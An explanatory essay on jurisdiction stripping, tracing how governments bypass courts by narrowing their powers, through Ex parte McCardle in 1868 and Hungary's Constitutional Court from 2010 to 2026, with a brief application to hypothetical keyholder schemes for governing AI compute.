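# Bypassing independent bodies by removing their powers, and what this means for keyholders of AI computing power

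## Taking away an institution's powers while leaving its members in place

Most states give some decisions to bodies that the government of the day does not control, such as courts that review laws, competition offices that review mergers, and electoral commissions that count votes. A government obstructed by such a body can change its membership by appointing friendly members, adding seats or forcing opponents out. It can instead leave the members in place and change what they may decide.

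An independent body is a court, regulator or board whose members the government cannot direct or dismiss at will, such as the U.S. Supreme Court, whose justices hold office for life. Capture means gaining control of such a body by choosing, replacing or pressuring its members. *Comparative Court-Packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2022) describes how Argentina's President Carlos Menem enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to nine in 1990, which gave him four seats to fill at once.

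Jurisdiction is the set of matters a body has legal power to decide. A tax court, for example, hears tax disputes but not divorces. Jurisdiction stripping removes matters from that set while the body and its members stay in place. Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, cites Hungary, where the governing majority elected in 2010 took many fiscal questions away from the Constitutional Court. Someone also has to decide whether a particular matter falls within a body's jurisdiction. A judge makes this scope decision when she tells a claimant that he has come to the wrong court.

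A government can get round an independent body in at least five ways:

1. Removing a subject. The legislature deletes a topic from the list of things the body may decide, as with Hungary's fiscal questions.
2. Narrowing the permitted grounds of review. The body still receives the cases but may ask fewer questions about them. Huq (2018), in *Democratic Erosion and the Courts*, describes a Hungarian constitutional change of 2013 that confined judges to questions of procedure and closed off the substance of a law.
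3. Moving cases. The government sends disputes to a different body, often a new one that it expects to be friendlier. Communist Czechoslovakia had a State Court from 1948 to 1952, which the regime set up to stage show trials of its opponents.
4. Exempting or relabelling. A rule frees a named person, activity or object from the body's reach, or an official changes its legal label so that the old rule no longer covers it. A board that licenses hospitals loses one on the day a ministry registers it as a research station.
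5. Acting where the body cannot see. The law may not change at all. An agency that ought to ask a court for permission does not ask, and the court, which acts only on requests, never learns of the matter.

The first three usually need a legislature, while an executive can often do the last two alone. The list is not complete. By Huq's account, Poland's governing party changed the voting rule in constitutional cases after 2015 so that the Constitutional Tribunal would strike down fewer laws, and it rearranged the flow of cases to the judges. These changes made the Tribunal's power harder to use without removing any subject from its jurisdiction.

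A scheme for controlling artificial intelligence through its hardware would face the same difficulty. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A keyholder is a person or institution that must give cryptographic approval before anyone may use specified compute. A scheme might, for example, require three of five keyholders to approve each very large training run. No government appears to have put such a scheme into force. Under one, someone would have to decide which runs count as very large, and whoever made that decision could leave all five keyholders in office with nothing to approve. Courts have faced the five forms of bypass many times, so their record is the natural place to look for ways keyholders might fail.

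### Ex parte McCardle

An unusually clear example comes from the United States just after its Civil War. In 1867 Congress put every former Confederate state except Tennessee under military command. Opponents thought this was unconstitutional and had some reason to hope that the Supreme Court agreed. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the Court had held that the army could not try civilians in Indiana while the ordinary courts there were open.

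William McCardle, a newspaper editor in Mississippi, wrote that the officers in charge of the South belonged in a penitentiary. On 8 November 1867 the army arrested him on charges that included libel and inciting insurrection. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Ex parte McCardle* (2020), a case history with original documents, the local commander ordered a trial before a military commission. McCardle asked a federal circuit court for a writ of habeas corpus, an order that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. The judge refused, and McCardle appealed to the Supreme Court under an act of February 1867, which Congress had passed to protect freed slaves from unfair state courts.

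Senator Lyman Trumbull, who represented the government, asked the justices to dismiss the appeal for lack of jurisdiction. On 17 February 1868 they unanimously declined, deciding for themselves how far their jurisdiction reached. They held that the 1867 act covered every possible case of unlawful imprisonment and that the right of appeal was just as wide.

Argument on the merits took four days in March and ended on the 9th. By then, the Court's critics in Congress had tried two other remedies, which Justice Harold Burton described in a 1955 article reprinted by the Federal Judicial Center. One bill would have required two-thirds of the justices to agree before the Court could strike down any statute. The House passed it, but the Senate did not act on it. Another bill, which also failed, would have barred the Court from hearing any case arising from the Reconstruction Acts, the laws that set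 up military rule. House Republicans then succeeded with a narrower measure, a clause added to a routine bill about tax appeals. The clause repealed the part of the 1867 act that allowed appeals to the Supreme Court, and it applied to appeals already under way.

The bill passed with little debate. President Andrew Johnson, who was facing an impeachment trial, vetoed it on 25 March and warned of a precedent that might "sweep away every check on arbitrary and unconstitutional legislation". The Senate overrode him by 33 votes to 9 and the House by 115 to 57, barely the two-thirds required. The repeal became law on 27 March, eighteen days after the lawyers finished arguing.

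Representative Schenck, who supported the repeal, openly told the House that he had lost confidence in the majority of the Court and thought it his duty "to clip the wings of that court". The justices put the case off for a year before hearing argument on the repeal, and the report of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex parte McCardle* records how the lawyers disputed its purpose. McCardle's counsel argued that the act's general language concealed a specific aim, and that a law forbidding judgment in McCardle's case by name would have had the same effect. Trumbull and his colleague answered that the act covered all cases for all time, and that the charge of a hidden target was unwarranted.

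On 12 April 1869 the Court dismissed the appeal without dissent and declined to consider Congress's motive. The Constitution gives the Court appellate jurisdiction "with such exceptions, and under such regulations, as the Congress shall make", and Congress had explicitly made an exception. "Jurisdiction is power to declare the law," Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote, and a court that has lost it can only announce the fact and dismiss the case. The eight justices who had heard the first argument still held their seats, but Congress had taken from them one route of appeal, and with it the case most likely to test military rule in the South. The Court never ruled definitively on whether that rule was constitutional.

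The loss was narrower than it first appears, though. Chase ended by pointing out that the repeal affected only appeals under the 1867 act and left the Court's older habeas powers alone. In October 1869, in *Ex parte Yerger*, the Court used those older powers to take up the case of another Mississippian in military custody. It added that a law like the 1868 repeal was hardly justifiable without a pressing public emergency. In 1871, in *United States v. Klein*, the Court for the first time struck down a statute restricting federal jurisdiction.

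### Why a government may prefer this course

Judges' terms rarely line up with elections, so a new government may wait years for a vacancy. Kosař and Šipulová observe that a government unwilling to wait can stop carrying out rulings, put pressure on sitting judges, limit the court's jurisdiction or change its composition. A regime loses legitimacy when it defies rulings. Shrinking a court openly interferes with judicial independence and is hard to justify in public. Kosař and Šipulová do not assess limits on jurisdiction in the same way, but the McCardle repeal suggests why they might appeal to a government.

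The repeal was quick because Congress needed no vacancy, no candidate and no grounds for dismissing anybody. It was also obscure. The repealing clause identified the 1867 act only by its date and title, so readers could not tell which appeal it affected unless they already knew. Some Democrats in Congress found out only afterwards what they had let through. A government that uses this method can also still point to a court with the same members, hearing arguments and issuing judgments as before. Versteeg argues that attacking a widely respected court is risky because voters may punish the attacker. If that is right, a government has an obvious reason to prefer a measure that most voters would not recognise as an attack.

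For a government, the drawback of stripping a court's powers is that the court only stops ruling against it on one subject, whereas a captured court can approve whatever the government does next. This may be why Huq judges that the governing party's control over appointments was Hungary's most consequential change, ahead of the limits on review.

Stripping is also harder to enact than the events of 1868 might suggest. Chicago Policy Review's *Democrats Can Do More Than Pack the Court* reports at least 64 jurisdiction-stripping bills in Congress between 1935 and 1981. *Court-Stripping, Court-Packing, and Court-Defying* (Bradley and Siegel, 2026) finds that no proposal in the later twentieth century to strip the Supreme Court's power over school prayer, abortion, busing and other issues succeeded. A 2004 bill to protect the words "under God" in the Pledge of Allegiance got furthest, passing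 the House but failing in the Senate. Enacting such a bill quickly depends on having the votes, and in March 1868 the majority had two-thirds of both chambers.

### Whether jurisdiction stripping is legitimate

Legislatures everywhere set the jurisdiction of courts, and they often remove powers that nobody misses. *Jurisdiction Stripping* (Donahue, 2026), a briefing for the advocacy group Fix the Court, cites law professor Laura Dolbow's catalogue of 190 American statutory provisions that expressly bar courts from reviewing the actions of federal agencies. So the existence of a limit proves very little by itself. For about seventy-five years, American scholars have argued over how far the power to set such limits goes, mostly in relation to the Supreme Court.

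What Bradley and Siegel call the traditional view relies on the constitutional text. It holds that because the text lets Congress make exceptions and sets no limit on their number, Congress may make as many as it likes, provided it violates no other part of the Constitution, such as the guarantee of equal protection. Charles Black gave a democratic reason for welcoming this. He thought it defensible for unelected judges to strike down the laws of elected legislators only because the legislators could withdraw the judges' power to do so.

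Ryan Doerfler and Samuel Moyn recommend using this permission. As the Chicago Policy Review summarises it, their article *Democratizing the Supreme Court* argues that reformers focus too much on who sits on the Court and too little on how much power it holds. Adding friendly justices leaves that power intact for the next majority to capture. A statute barring the Court from reviewing climate legislation, for example, would return the matter to elected bodies. The review adds that the other party would have less cause to retaliate than if the Court were enlarged, and that the death of a justice would no longer throw national politics into turmoil.

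Donahue collects several objections, including some from people who share the aim. President Biden's commission on the Supreme Court doubted that stripping only that court of jurisdiction would make the judiciary more democratic, because the power to interpret the Constitution would pass to lower courts, which might disagree with one another, rather than to Congress. Leah Litman favours stripping but wants Congress to fix its own democratic defects first, starting with partisan gerrymandering. Dan Epps expects the Court to find a way round most restrictions, although he accepts that the threat of them might make it more cautious. Others worry that political minorities may need protection from the majority that writes the jurisdictional rules. Nikolas Bowie answers that the Court has often struck down laws meant to protect minorities.

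The main legal challenge to the traditional view is the essential functions thesis, which holds that exceptions to the Supreme Court's jurisdiction must not destroy the Court's essential role in the constitutional plan. Henry Hart proposed it in 1953 without much explanation. Leonard Ratner made it more usable in 1960 by identifying two essential functions, keeping federal law supreme over state law and keeping its meaning uniform across the country. He concluded that Congress may not bar the Court from every case on a particular subject. Bradley and Siegel think this list is too short. They argue that some institution must also protect basic rights, check the President and the rest of the political branches, break deadlocks between those branches and police the rules of democratic competition, and that the Court is generally the best placed to do it. In their view, the reasoning that made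 supremacy and uniformity essential makes these functions essential too. They also argue that McCardle at most allows Congress to close one route of appeal while another stays open, and that it may be better understood as a mistake that later Congresses declined to repeat.

Gerald Gunther replied that the thesis confuses what Congress should not do with what it cannot do. Court decisions have not settled the matter. In *Felker v. Turpin* (1996), the Court accepted a restriction on its review of repeat habeas petitions after finding that prisoners could still petition it directly. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), it struck down a law that removed habeas jurisdiction over foreign detainees, but it did so under a separate clause protecting habeas corpus. In *Patchak v. Zinke* (2018), four justices, one short of a majority, appeared to favour a broad reading of *McCardle*.

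The democratic defence seems strongest where voters can still correct the legislature, and Doerfler says that voters can remove members of Congress who abuse the power. The defence is much weaker if the legislature stops courts from hearing cases about the conduct of elections, because the majority would then be weakening the control that is supposed to restrain it. Bradley and Siegel count democratic competition among the essential functions, which addresses that danger more directly than Ratner's two functions do.

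### Stripping among other attacks on courts

Comparative scholars treat jurisdiction stripping as a form of court-curbing, which covers any actual change to a court's institutional power by legislative means. Versteeg includes both stripping and packing. Kosař and Šipulová also use the term for both, but distinguish between them. They define packing as a deliberate and irregular change in the composition of an existing court that creates a new majority or restricts the old one. They class stripping a court's jurisdiction, creating a new court, and merging or abolishing old ones as institutional measures, separate from packing. They also list procedural measures, such as a higher quorum, and financial ones, such as a smaller budget.

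The distinction between removing a court's powers and changing its members is useful for analysis, but governments readily combine the two. In Versteeg's account, Hungary's governing majority changed how parliament nominates constitutional judges, enlarged the court, excluded fiscal matters from its review, and abolished a procedure that had let any citizen bring a challenge. Each change alone would have weakened the court, and together they left it with fewer cases, on fewer subjects, heard by judges the governing party had chosen. Kosař and Šipulová also point out that many high courts work in small panels, so a government may need to control only the panel that hears election or disciplinary cases. A rule sending sensitive cases to that panel would then take power from the court's other judges while leaving them in office.

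Huq adds that politicians who expect resistance can weaken the courts beforehand by constitutional amendment, statute or bullying. Versteeg finds that courts have few defences once this begins. They can declare the measure unlawful, but there is no authority above the state to enforce the ruling. These conclusions rest on a handful of countries, and Huq says that there are too few cases of democratic decline for statistical analysis to help. The cases show what governments have managed to do, but not how often removing powers works on its own.

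### Telling ordinary adjustment from bypass

Between 1891 and 1988, Congress repeatedly ended the Supreme Court's obligation to hear certain classes of appeal and let the justices choose which of those appeals to hear. Formally, these changes were exceptions to the Court's jurisdiction, as the 1868 repeal was, but hardly anyone regards them as an attack on the Court. Four tests help to explain the difference.

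The first test is timing. Versteeg suggests watching one court over the years and treating a loss of power as a warning when it follows decisions that the governing majority opposed. The test also has to include decisions the majority merely fears, because in McCardle Congress acted before the Court had ruled on military government. The later changes came after the justices complained that compulsory appeals were overwhelming them, and were not a response to any ruling.

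Another test is who benefits. The 1868 change benefited the congressional majority, whose statute was under challenge. The later changes gave the Court more control over its work and more time for important questions of federal law. This test is only suggestive, because a government can also benefit from a sensible reform.

A third test is whether the change applies to pending cases. The 1868 clause expressly did, and by then it could hardly have served its purpose otherwise. Chase replied that courts ordinarily treat a repealed statute as if it had never existed, except for matters already closed, and so a change that affects pending cases need not be sinister. But a legislature that only wants a tidier court system can usually let pending cases finish.

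The last test is whether another independent body takes over the decision. After the McCardle repeal, federal circuit courts could still hear habeas petitions and the Supreme Court kept its older, less convenient powers, so a weaker check on military detention remained. Moving the decision to a specialist court with equally secure judges would pass this test more easily, while moving it to a ministry would fail. This test probably deserves the most weight because it directly shows whether anyone outside the government still decides.

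The tests of timing and benefit are awkward for courts that refuse to examine a legislature's motives, as the Supreme Court did in 1869 and many courts would today. Even a judge as cautious as Chief Justice Chase could check how a law treats pending cases and which substitute body it chooses, because both appear in its text.

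## Hungary's Constitutional Court and the tax laws it could not review, 2010 to 2026

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democrat ally won more than two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to amend the constitution on their own. The Constitutional Court was the main body that could still stop them. It is separate from the ordinary courts and is the only body that can annul an act of parliament. By the end of the year, the Court had annulled one of the new majority's taxes, and parliament had barred the Court from reviewing most tax law. That limit lasted until July 2026, when another party with two-thirds of the seats removed it.

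### The severance tax

The new majority wanted to recover large payments that senior public officials had collected on leaving their jobs. It imposed a 98 per cent tax on severance pay above a threshold, including money that people had already received. A tax on past income is hard to defend before a constitutional court, so parliament first amended the constitution. According to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013), the amendment permitted a retroactive tax on bonuses that former high-ranking officials had received contrary to "good morals". The Venice Commission is a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which Hungary belongs.

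On 28 October 2010 the Court annulled the tax anyway, holding that a payment the law allowed at the time could not be contrary to good morals. In November parliament amended the constitution again to expressly allow retroactive taxation, and passed the tax a second time, reaching back five years. It also limited the Court's jurisdiction, so that the judges could review budget and tax laws only against a short list of rights.

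The second version of the tax came before the Court within months. On 10 May 2011 the judges annulled part of it too, this time because it violated human dignity, one of the grounds on which the Court could still review tax laws.

The annulment that provoked the limit must have been the ruling of October 2010, because the Venice Commission was already criticising the limit in March 2011, two months before the second ruling. *Oda a Fidesz bosszúja* (roughly "so much for Fidesz's revenge"), a news report by Windisch (2026), dates the annulment to 2011.

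The May 2011 ruling also shows that the limit did not disable the Court at once. The judges could still review the tax that had started the dispute if they were willing to interpret human dignity broadly. Most of them had joined the Court before Fidesz came to power, and the party's enlargement of the Court from eleven judges to fifteen did not take effect until that September.

### How the limit worked

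A new constitution, the Fundamental Law, came into force on 1 January 2012 and carried the limit over in Article 37(4). The article applied for as long as state debt exceeded half of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces in a year. It covered acts of parliament on the central budget and its implementation, on central taxes, duties and contributions, on customs duties, and on the central conditions for local taxes. The Court could annul such an act for its content only if it violated one of four rights or groups of rights:

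- human dignity and the right to life
- the protection of personal data
- freedom of religion, conscience and thought
- the rights that go with Hungarian citizenship

It could also still annul an act if parliament had broken the Fundamental Law's procedural rules in passing it.

Suppose state debt is 75 per cent of GDP, and parliament passes an act taxing the profits of foreign-owned supermarkets at 60 per cent and those of Hungarian-owned ones at 9 per cent. A foreign owner asks the Court to annul the act.

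1. The judges check what kind of law it is. An act on a central tax falls under Article 37(4).
2. They check the debt. It is above half of GDP, so the limit applies.
3. They look at the owner's grounds. He argues that the tax confiscates his property and treats him worse than his competitors. Neither property nor equal treatment is on the list, so the judges must turn him away without deciding whether he is right.

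If the tax form required the owner to state his religion, the judges could review that requirement. If a minister had imposed the levy by decree, they could test it against every right in the Fundamental Law, because the limit applied only to acts of parliament.

People who object to a tax usually say that it takes too much or singles them out, and courts hear those complaints under the rights to property and to equal treatment. Parliament left both rights out of the article's exceptions, which removed most of the arguments available in a tax case, even though the exceptions for fundamental rights looked generous. The severance tax shows how much the right to property mattered. The tax stayed in force for more recent payments, and on 14 May 2013 the European Court of Human Rights held in *N.K.M. v. Hungary* that charging it to a dismissed civil servant had violated the right to property.

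That judgment was the closest substitute for the lost review, though a weak one. The Strasbourg court can order a state to compensate an applicant, but it cannot annul a tax. A Hungarian taxpayer with a property complaint had no other domestic court that could strike the act down, whereas American prisoners could still go to a federal circuit court after the McCardle repeal of 1868.

The limit never lapsed, although the debt condition made it look temporary. Hungary's debt was well above half of GDP when the Fundamental Law came into force, and it stayed above that level. The condition also created a bad incentive, since a government that kept borrowing kept its tax laws safe from review. Under Article 37(7), added in 2013, an act of parliament sets out how to calculate state debt and GDP, so the majority whose laws were protected could also decide how to measure whether the protection still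 applied. It had no need to exploit this power because debt was so far above the threshold.

The Venice Commission had objected to the limit from the start. In its view, a constitutional court needs jurisdiction broad enough to oversee all the rights the constitution guarantees, and a court that can apply only part of the constitution to some laws lacks that jurisdiction. The Commission added that the rule gave the impression that reducing the debt was so important that parliament might pursue it even through unconstitutional laws.

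In June 2013 the Hungarian government defended the limit as temporary and narrow in its *Comments of the Government of Hungary on the Draft Opinion*. It said the Court could still review in full any fiscal act before it took effect and any decree afterwards. It added that the Court could always examine procedure and check whether an act complied with Hungary's treaties. The government also cited the severance tax as proof that the Court could still protect fundamental rights, since the judges had annulled part of that tax on the ground of dignity.

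Some of these arguments have merit. The European Convention on Human Rights protects property, so a Court free to apply treaties to tax acts could in principle have restored the missing right. But that makes it odd that parliament left property off the list of rights the Court could still enforce against tax laws. The Court could review an act before it took effect only if someone asked it to, such as the President of the Republic, whom parliament elects. Parliament had also passed the limit in direct response to the first severance ruling, so the government was citing the judges' way around the limit as evidence that it did little harm.

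### The Fourth Amendment

The fiscal limit was already more than two years old when parliament adopted the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law on 11 March 2013, though writers often attribute the limit to that amendment. The amendment extended the limit and made several other changes to what the Court could decide.

Many of these came from the Transitional Provisions, a text that parliament had adopted at the end of 2011 to accompany the new constitution. In December 2012 the Court annulled a large part of that text on formal grounds. The government then argued that the ruling had obliged parliament to put the annulled provisions into the Fundamental Law. The Venice Commission disagreed, noting that the Court had told parliament to decide which of the subjects needed new rules and what kind of law should contain them, but had not told it to readopt anything.

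#### Tax laws after the debt falls

The new Article 37(5) set out what would happen once state debt fell below half of GDP. In the government's English translation of the Hungarian Parliament's *Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013), the limit on review "shall also be applicable to such period" for acts that came into force while debt was above that level. The Venice Commission took this to mean that those acts would never be open to full review. Before 2013, the supermarket owner could have returned to the Court with a property argument once debt had fallen, but on the Commission's reading he now never could.

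The Hungarian Government replied that the Commission had completely misread the article. It said that once debt fell below the limit, the Court could review every budget and tax act in full, including those from the high-debt years. The only restriction, it said, was that annulments would not apply retroactively. The Commission answered that it could not find this meaning in the English text, but it accepted that the translation might be wrong and offered to look at another.

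The words "to such period" give the government's reading some support, because they can refer to a law's effects during the high-debt years rather than to the law as a whole. On either reading, a taxpayer who had paid an unfair tax in those years could not recover the money on grounds of property or equality. Neither reading was tested in practice, because the debt never fell far enough.

#### Amendments to the constitution

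Under Article 24(5), the Court may review a constitutional amendment only for procedure, for example whether two-thirds of members of parliament voted for it. It may not consider whether the amendment's content conflicts with the rest of the Fundamental Law. The president can request a review before the amendment is published. The government, a quarter of members of parliament or any of three senior office-holders can request one within thirty days after publication.

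The government presented Article 24(5) as an increase in the Court's power, because in earlier cases the judges had declined to review constitutional provisions at all. The Venice Commission thought that this overlooked the Court's ruling on the Transitional Provisions, in which the judges wrote that a constitutional rule must meet requirements of substance as well as procedure, and that they might in some cases check whether it did. Article 24(5) confirmed that the Court could review procedure, but stopped it from developing a power to review content.

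The Commission conceded that in many European countries no court reviews the content of a constitutional amendment, since the people's representatives are supposed to have the last word on the constitution. Austria is an exception. Its Constitutional Court warned in 1988 that repeatedly amending the constitution to save unconstitutional laws might count as a total revision, for which a two-thirds vote would not be enough. In 2001 it struck down a constitutional provision that would have prevented it from reviewing that same provision. Israel's Supreme Court also struck down a constitutional amendment in 2024.

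Hungary's judges instead wrote, in a decision a few months after the Fourth Amendment, that they would not extend their powers over the constitution "without an express and explicit authorisation". They said they would still take account of Hungary's treaties and the basic principles of international law. The Court thus accepted the narrower view of its own jurisdiction, and thirteen years later it did the same for a different government.

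#### Annulled rules written into the constitution

Article 24(5) mattered even more because parliament had regularly put rules the Court had annulled into the constitution, where the Court could not review them. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Provisions of the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary*, a table by a human rights group, lists the Court's rulings beside the articles that contradict them.

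In November 2012, for example, the Court had held that punishing people for being homeless was incompatible with human dignity. The amendment allowed parliament and local councils to outlaw living in certain public places. In January 2013 the Court had rejected a rule confining campaign advertisements to the public media. The amendment brought back a version of that rule for parties with national lists. On 1 March 2013 the Court had ruled that parliament should not be the only body to decide which religious groups counted as churches, because it might decide on political grounds. Ten days later parliament wrote its own power to recognise churches into the Fundamental Law.

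The Hungarian Government argued that returning to the subject of a decision was different from overruling it. It said that the new provisions differed from the annulled ones, and that most of them only enabled parliament to legislate, so the Court could review any legislation that followed. The first claim is partly right for advertising, because the new rule was narrower than the annulled one and left newspapers, posters and the internet free. But it again barred political parties from advertising on commercial television and radio during campaigns. The argument about enabling clauses is weaker, because judges could still review a council's ban on sleeping in a park, but the constitution they applied now permitted such bans.

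This method reached further than the fiscal limit, which had required an article listing the laws and rights concerned. Once Article 24(5) was in place, parliament could shield a rule on any subject from review by writing it into the Fundamental Law, without mentioning the Court. Government representatives told the Venice Commission that amending a constitution is a sovereign act. The Commission agreed, and said that the power to amend is a proper check on a constitutional court. But it thought a majority could justify using that power against the Court's rulings only in particular cases, after thorough preparation and wide public debate, and with broad political agreement.

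#### Earlier rulings, deadlines and a special tax

The amendment also repealed all the rulings that the Court had given before the Fundamental Law came into force, including the 1990 ruling that abolished the death penalty. The rulings kept their legal effects, so a law annulled in 1995 stayed annulled, but the Court's reasoning lost its formal standing. The Venice Commission saw no need for the repeal, because the Court could already depart from old decisions if it gave reasons. The Commission worried most about ordinary judges, who relied on two decades of rulings to understand the constitution.

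The Hungarian Government replied that the repeal was largely symbolic and did not void the rulings. It named three decisions since the amendment in which the Constitutional Court had cited its older rulings. The government seems to have had the stronger argument about that court, but its examples could not show how lower courts would behave.

Other provisions made the Court's jurisdiction harder or more unpleasant to use without reducing it. When an ordinary judge asked whether a law was constitutional, the Court had thirty days to answer. While debt was high, if a court ruling obliged the state to pay more than the budget allowed, parliament had to create a special contribution to cover it, labelled as being for that purpose. The Commission warned that the public would blame the judges for a tax that an unlawful act of the government or parliament had caused. In June 2013 the government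 offered to extend the deadline to ninety days and promised to delete the special contribution. The Commission welcomed this, but suggested nine months as a more realistic deadline.

#### Moving cases between courts

The Fourth Amendment also affected ordinary courts. Article 27(4) allowed the President of the National Office for the Judiciary, who administered the courts, to send particular cases to a court other than the one that would normally hear them. The stated reason was to spread the workload and shorten delays. Parliament elected this official for nine years.

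In December 2011 the Constitutional Court ruled that giving the Supreme Prosecutor a similar power violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Parliament first gave that power a basis in the Transitional Provisions, but the Fourth Amendment dropped the prosecutor's power and kept the administrator's. The Venice Commission objected that transfers breach the principle of the lawful judge, under which general rules must determine in advance which court hears a case. An official who can choose the court after a case has arisen may be able to choose the likely result, even if every judge in the country is independent.

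On 7 June 2013, a week before the Commission adopted its opinion, the government announced that it would abolish transfers and propose repealing Article 27(4). Cases already transferred would stay where they were. In a paper that followed the opinion, the Hungarian Government (2013) said transfers would end on 1 July 2013.

#### The Commission's verdict

The government withdrew the provisions on transfers and on the special contribution but kept the limits on what the Constitutional Court could decide. In *Hungary*, the Venice Commission welcomed the concessions but concluded that the amendment "seriously undermines the possibilities of constitutional review" and treats the constitution as a political instrument of the majority. The Commission advised against judging a rule by whether another country has the same one, because each constitution balances powers differently and a provision that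 is harmless in one may be harmful in another.

The Hungarian Government called these conclusions "disproportionately severe" compared with the analysis that preceded them. It complained that the Commission had judged bare constitutional clauses by the risks they might create and had mostly ignored the laws that would implement them. That fairly describes the Commission's method, which it called "risk oriented". The complaint is weaker for Articles 24(5) and 37(5), because they limited the Court directly, without any further law.

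All these changes required a two-thirds majority in parliament and a public vote on the text of the constitution. By contrast, the government needed only a decree to exempt a large media merger from competition review in 2018.

### The new majority of 2026

After sixteen years of Fidesz government, Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won the April 2026 parliamentary election with a majority large enough to amend the constitution. *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, describes how the new government set out to dismantle what Fidesz had built. In June, a constitutional amendment limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including years already served, which prevented Viktor Orbán from returning.

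A much broader measure, the Seventeenth Amendment, followed on 13 July. It passed by 139 votes to 6, with 133 needed in a parliament of 199. It restored the Court's power to review budget and tax laws. In June, Windisch had reported this as a plan to restore the Court's full jurisdiction. The amendment also ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, limited how long members of parliament could serve, and brought back an age limit of seventy for constitutional judges.

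The amendment that returned jurisdiction to the Constitutional Court also removed the Fiscal Council's veto over the budget. Parliament had needed the consent of this three-member body to pass a budget. A refusal could have endangered the new government, because the president may dissolve a parliament that has not passed a budget by the end of March. There are reasonable arguments for letting an elected parliament decide its own budget, but the removal also benefited the majority that voted for it, and no other body received the veto.

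Fidesz, now in opposition, asked the Court to annul four provisions of the Sixteenth and Seventeenth Amendments. Népszava's *Ma tárgyalja az Alkotmánybíróság a Tisza-kormány Alaptörvény-módosításai elleni fideszes beadványokat* (2026) lists them as the removal of the president, the limit on parliamentary terms, the judges' age limit, and a rule that let the state take back its founder's rights over public-interest asset management foundations and so dissolve them. On 14 August the Court rejected the petition about the foundations for lack of jurisdiction, as ma.hu's *Visszautasította az Alkotmánybíróság a Fidesz egyik alaptörvény-módosítás elleni beadványát* (2026) reported. It rejected the other three on 17 August.

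Zoltai (2026), in *Mindegyik Fidesz-beadványt elutasította az Alkotmánybíróság, Baka András elfoglalhatja Magyarország köztársasági elnöki székét*, describes the judges' reasoning in the case about the president. They started from Article 24(5) and found that enough members had voted for the amendment, the speaker and the president had signed it, and the official gazette had published it. With the procedure in order, they had no authority to examine whether the content was proper or concealed another purpose. The Fundamental Law has no unamendable core they could measure an amendment against. They also saw no reason to refer questions about EU law to the EU's court.

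Fidesz tried to get round Article 24(5) by presenting its objection to the parliamentary term limit as procedural. Magyar Nemzet's *Visszautasított minden beadványt az Alkotmánybíróság, nem vizsgálták az alaptörvény-módosítás tartalmát* (2026) reports the petitioners' argument that the rule attached a new penalty to terms politicians had already served, and that parliament could not use the amending procedure for such a purpose. The judges refused to consider this, answering that it was a question of substance because the petitioners had identified no procedural rule that parliament had broken. The refusal resembles Chief Justice Chase's in 1869, when he declined to consider why Congress had repealed McCardle's right of appeal.

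Five judges dissented in the case about the president. Ildikó Marosi agreed with the result but sharply criticised how two-thirds majorities legislate, and wrote that the real restraint on them is constitutional culture, not legal rules alone. Sereg (2026), in *Az Alkotmánybíróság utolsó döntése felért egy beismeréssel*, read the decision as an admission that the Court has no real control over the content of the Fundamental Law.

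President Sulyok could do little to resist. Another provision of the Fourth Amendment requires the president to sign a constitutional amendment within five days unless he finds a procedural fault, so he signed the one that ended his own term. Fidesz had used the same technique in 2012, when the Fundamental Law came into force with a provision ending the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka. In August 2026 Baka was in line to succeed Sulyok.

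Tisza restored review of tax laws but left in force Article 24(5), another limit that Fidesz had placed on the Court. Five weeks later, that article protected Tisza's own amendment. Whether or not this was deliberate, a new majority has less reason to repeal a limit on a court once it benefits from that limit. A future two-thirds majority could also remove the restored review by another amendment, and the judges could check only whether parliament had followed the procedure.

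### Separating the limits from the change of judges

It is hard to tell from the Hungarian record how much of the Court's decline came from the loss of jurisdiction and how much from capture, because Fidesz pursued both. While it was narrowing what the Court could decide, it also changed how parliament nominated judges and added four seats, as Versteeg records. Parliament elects constitutional judges for twelve years by a two-thirds majority, so for most of the period Fidesz could fill the vacancies. If the Court annulled few of the government's important laws in later years, that could be because the judges lacked jurisdiction or because they agreed with the government, and counting rulings cannot separate the two.

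Adding seats did not immediately make the Court obedient. Between July 2012 and March 2013, the enlarged Court ruled against the parliamentary majority on student grants, homelessness, the definition of the family, the Transitional Provisions, campaign advertising and the recognition of churches. The Fourth Amendment responded to each of these decisions. This suggests that parliament restricted the Court's jurisdiction partly because the new appointments had not yet given it control. Huq, who ranks control over appointments as the more consequential change in Hungary, may still be right about the longer run, since parliament's control grew with each vacancy.

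The rulings of August 2026 offer a better comparison, because this time the judges' party ties and the limit on the Court's jurisdiction favoured different outcomes. Parliaments dominated by Fidesz had chosen almost all the judges. The dissenters included Péter Polt, the Court's president, who had been Supreme Prosecutor in 2013, and Tünde Handó, who then ran the National Office for the Judiciary. If party loyalty had decided the case, Fidesz would have had a good chance of winning. It lost, and the majority relied on a limit that Fidesz had written. This is the clearest evidence from Hungary that a limit on jurisdiction can work regardless of who the judges are.

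This is one set of rulings, though, and it may have other explanations. Some judges may have read the article as written, as they would have for any government. Others may have been unwilling to confront a new majority that could amend the constitution at will and had already touched on the judges' own position. The age limit does not seem to threaten all of them, since Magyar Nemzet describes it as applying gradually, to judges parliament elects in future.

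The government has since turned to the Court's budget. By law the Court must receive at least as much each year as the year before, though this minimum is not adjusted for inflation. Parliament dropped a separate guarantee for staff costs in September 2026. Portfolio's *Megszüntetné az Alkotmánybíróság egy fontos előjogát a kormány* (2026) reports that a finance ministry bill would now remove the minimum as well. Other provisions would still fix the judges' salaries, and the Court would still draft its own budget proposal, which the government must pass to parliament unchanged. But parliament could then approve less than the year before, and the Court might have to postpone purchases or cut its running costs.

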